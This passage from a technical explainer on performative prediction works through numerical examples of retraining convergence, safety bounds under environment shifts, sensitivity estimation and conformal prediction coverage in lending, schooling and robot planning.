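| Retraining, latest round's error only | 95.23% | 88.77% | 92.11% |
| Retraining, all rounds' errors | 95.24% | 94.67% | 96.60% |

Ignoring earlier errors made almost no difference when feedback was mild, and the same was true in two simulations that were more realistic. In one, predictions about students decided who received extra support. In the other, a language model learned when to answer quickly and when to reason at length, using training labels that depended on its own earlier choices. Failing to retrain was much worse than ignoring earlier errors in all the settings.

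To estimate *g*, the company deploys slightly altered versions of its model, one for every parameter, and compares the resulting data. A model with fifty parameters therefore takes fifty extra deployments in each round. The intervals for the stable value also include an allowance for the distance that retraining has yet to cover. This allowance shrinks by the factor *εβ*/*γ* in each round, where *γ* here measures the curvature of the loss. The same factor must be below 1 for retraining to converge. The company can estimate *g* from the altered versions only near the models it deployed, whereas *ε* has to hold for all models. The coverage guarantee is also asymptotic, so it becomes exact only as the number of cases per round grows.

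### Moving a safety proof to a new environment

A controller that acts repeatedly needs a guarantee for a sequence of steps. Suppose a company has proved, using a world model fitted under its old policy, that a new controller fails with probability at most *p* over *H* steps. Once the company deploys it, other agents respond, and the transition probabilities in each state change by at most *δ* in total variation.

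We can bound the new failure probability by comparing a run in the modelled environment with a run in the real one. As long as both are in the same state, we can choose their random draws so that they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − *δ*. The two runs therefore stay identical for all *H* steps with probability at least (1 − *δ*)*ᴴ*, which is at least 1 − *Hδ*. The controller can fail in the real environment only if it also fails in the modelled one or the runs separate, so its failure probability is at most *p* + *Hδ*. With *p* = 0.01, *δ* = 0.001 and *H* = 100, this is 0.11, eleven times the proved figure. With *H* = 1000, the bound exceeds 1 and is useless.

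Computer scientists who check probabilistic systems have studied similar bounds so that they can replace a large model with a smaller one that behaves almost the same. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (2017) derives a tight bound on the difference between finite sequences of events in two such systems. It also includes a warning that under another published definition of "almost the same", the difference can reach 1 in two steps, however small the permitted error. For example, if a company checks only that no single transition probability has changed by more than 0.001, all the probability could still have moved from one group of 1,000 next states to another. If every state in the second group leads to a crash, the controller crashes on the second step. The limit *δ* therefore has to apply to the change in the total probability of every set of next states.

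*A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) notes that the bound covers only properties that depend on a limited number of steps. This limit matters because if a response raises the chance of a crash from zero to 0.001 per step, a car that drives forever will eventually crash.

Over long horizons, the bound can also be far too pessimistic. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) finds that a comparable bound approaches 1 exponentially fast, while the true difference is usually much smaller. The derivation counts the maximum error at every moment, even for runs that have already reached the goal and can no longer add to the error.

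At the crossing, the stepping-out rate changes by 0.6 times the change in the yielding rate, so with a *δ* of 0.001 the company could raise its yielding rate from 20 per cent to just under 20.2 per cent. For the courteous car, which yields 90 per cent of the time, *δ* is 0.42. The bound for a single encounter is 0.022 + 0.42 = 0.442, although the true risk is 0.064. The bound counts every extra pedestrian who steps out as a dangerous encounter, but the car yields to nine in ten of them. Redoing the proof with a stepping-out rate of 0.64 would give a much tighter bound.

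### Where the bound on the response comes from

Each of these guarantees requires an upper bound on the sensitivity that also holds for policies nobody has deployed. If a company deploys two policies, the difference in the resulting data divided by the distance between the policies gives a lower bound on the sensitivity, apart from sampling error. More deployments can raise this lower bound but, as with performative power, they can't provide an upper bound. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) makes the same point about functions in general, whose steepest slope, the Lipschitz constant, may occur where nobody sampled.

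The observed slope can be misleading, as it is for the school that helps students whose predicted chance of graduating is below 50 per cent. If the school tries predictions of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, every student graduates each time, so the estimated sensitivity is zero. But at a prediction of 0.5, the school helps nobody and nobody graduates.

An extra assumption about the function can help. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) proves under one such assumption that random sampling gives an overestimate of the Lipschitz constant with high probability. The failure probability is at most 3 exp(−*nκδ*^(2*d*−1)), where *n* is the number of samples, *d* the number of inputs, *δ* a tolerance and *κ* a constant that depends on *d*. With a tolerance of 0.1, each additional input multiplies the required number of samples by a hundred, apart from any change in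 *κ*. A company estimating a distribution map needs a deployment for each sample, whereas a control engineer may need only a quick measurement.

The bank that relaxes its threshold in steps can partly check its *τ* of 1.5 with the data it collects along the way. When it moved from 0.60 to 0.52, the risk was 18 per cent rather than the 14 per cent predicted from the old data, so the response added 0.5 per unit of threshold change. If it had added 2 per unit, the bank would have learned that *τ* was too low, but only after deploying the threshold. Even a long series of small additions doesn't show that the next step will be safe.

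An upper bound can come from knowing what people are able to do. In the lending example, nobody will find it worthwhile to raise their score by more than 0.2, whatever the cutoff, including cutoffs the lender has never used. But the bound has to use the lowest cost anyone faces and the highest value anyone places on a loan. In the Kenyan phone experiment, people differed so much in how easily they changed their behaviour that a bound based on the average cost would have been wrong for many of them.

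A company might also know the form of the response but not its exact strength. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov, 2025) studies responses in which the prediction changes the probability of an outcome linearly. For example, some patients who hear that their disease will progress may do worse because of the stress, which raises the probability of progression from *P* to (1 − *a*)*P* + *a*. Four constants describe the response, and if the company knows them, it can calculate the performative risk of any classifier from old data, without deploying anything, and choose a nearly optimal one.

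If the company knows only that each constant lies in some interval, and the lengths of the intervals add up to *ε*, then extra data from before deployment cannot remove the uncertainty. Kirev and colleagues prove that whatever method the company uses, there are cases in which its classifier's error exceeds the best possible by at least *ε*/4 with probability at least one half. Using the midpoints of the intervals can keep the excess to about *ε*. If *ε* is 0.2, the worst-case excess is therefore at least 5 percentage points with any method, and using the midpoints limits it to about 20, even with unlimited data.

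*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) replaces part of the assumption with a count. If a navigation company tests a new model on drivers in San Francisco, it can see how many of them changed their route because of the predictions. The paper's bounds on the model's error across the Bay Area use the share who did as an estimate for the whole area, and otherwise require only that the data change continuously with the model. In the worst case, the drivers in the test make the predictions come true and everyone else makes them false. The bounds therefore widen as the share of people who respond grows, which Rodemann and colleagues describe as a trade-off between changing a population and learning about it. In their example from German employment records, the bound grows as the agency assigns more people to job training. A test can greatly underestimate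 the share of people who respond, however, if people learn how to respond from one another, as when a trick spreads among the users of a service.

A company can also do without the bound and accept a weaker guarantee. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) contrasts its own method, which uses limits on how much the errors can change, with AdaptNC, which adjusts its prediction sets as errors occur. AdaptNC's guarantee concerns the long-run average, so a miss rate of 10 per cent over a thousand days could include a hundred consecutive days of misses after a change of policy.

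### When a cluster moves with the cutoff

Even with a known limit on the response, the guarantee depends on the distance measure used for that limit. Perdomo and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which is small when people move a short way. Mahrous and Di Pietro, like the *Hδ* argument, use total variation, which measures how much probability moves but not how far.

The lending example meets the Wasserstein condition. When the cutoff changes by a small amount *h*, most of the 200 applicants bunched at the cutoff move by *h*, adding about 0.2*h* to the average. A share of about *h* of all applicants, those at the edge, stop or start trying to reach the cutoff and move by about 0.2 each, adding another 0.2*h*. Reported scores therefore move by at most 0.4*h* on average, so the sensitivity is 0.4.

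No finite *L* satisfies the total variation condition. With a cutoff of 0.6, 20 per cent of applicants report exactly 0.6. If the lender raises the cutoff to 0.601, nobody reports exactly 0.6, so the probability of that report falls from 0.2 to 0 and the total variation is at least 0.2. A change of 0.001 in the cutoff therefore requires an *L* of at least 200, and a change of 0.0001 requires at least 2,000.

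Mahrous and Di Pietro state that strategic classification meets their condition whenever people's best responses change smoothly with the rule. The cluster is a counterexample, because its members move exactly as far as the cutoff does, yet the total variation still jumps. In Mahrous and Di Pietro's lending example, scores stay fixed and a loan changes only the borrower's chance of repaying. A small change in the cutoff then affects only the few people whose loan decision changes, so the condition holds.

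Coverage can fail in this way. Suppose the lender learns the outcome for every applicant and calibrates its prediction sets while using a cutoff of 0.699, just below the stable cutoff of 0.7. The target coverage is 90 per cent. The sets contain only "repay" for high scores and both "repay" and "default" for the rest. Calibration puts the dividing line at 0.699, so the cluster gets both outcomes, and the sets miss only the 4.5 per cent of applicants who score higher and default. When the lender moves to the stable cutoff, the cluster moves to 0.7 and crosses the line. The sets now contain only "repay" for 200 more people, of whom 80 will default, so coverage falls from 95.5 to 87.5 per cent. If the condition had held with *L* below 1, coverage could not have dropped below 89.9 per cent.

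The response limit in *Performative Risk Control* also fails here, although it is based on a Wasserstein distance. The paper applies the distance to losses, and a borrower's loss jumps when the score crosses a fixed line. If the line is 0.6, the lender counts 180 defaults per 1,000 applicants with a deployed cutoff of 0.6, but only 80 with a cutoff of 0.599, because the cluster then sits just below the line. The step-by-step method still works in this example because it only relaxes the rule. When the lender lowers the cutoff from 0.6 to 0.5, the estimate from the old data is 180 defaults and the true number is 245, a difference of 6.5 percentage points for a step of 0.1. A *τ* of 0.8 covers every step down to a cutoff of 0.4.

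The problem is smaller when people respond imprecisely. If they misjudge the cutoff by random errors with standard deviation *σ*, Jagadeesan and colleagues' result implies that *L* is at most 1/(2*σ*), which is 10 when *σ* is 0.05. A direct calculation for the lending example gives about 2, because most applicants are not near the cutoff. That is still above 1 on the lender's scale.

Another remedy is to add a buffer based on how far scores can move. If scores move by at most *w* on average, the share of people who move by more than *m* is at most *w*/*m*. For a change of 0.001 in the cutoff, *w* is at most 0.0004, so no more than 4 per cent of applicants move by more than 0.01. The lender can therefore raise its dividing line by 0.01, from 0.699 to 0.709. At the stable cutoff, anyone who defaults with a score above the new line either moved by more than 0.01 or was already above the old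 line. The sets therefore miss at most 4 + 4.5 = 8.5 per cent, which guarantees coverage of at least 91.5 per cent. The actual coverage is 95.8 per cent.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) uses a similar buffer for robots that move among people or other vehicles. The robot keeps clear of a zone around each agent's predicted path. The zone's radius is large enough to contain a chosen share of the agents' actual paths under the current policy. Before a policy update, the planner increases the radius by the furthest that the agents' paths could shift in response. If predictions are within 1.5 metres 95 per cent of the time and the update can shift a path by at most 0.4 metres, the new radius is 1.9 metres. This works even if every pedestrian shifts by 0.4 metres, which would make the total variation very large.

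The larger zone also changes the robot's behavior, and other agents may respond to that change. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* describes this circular dependence between the error bounds and the policy that uses them. The planner therefore has to calculate the shift for the policy it will deploy, including the larger zone.
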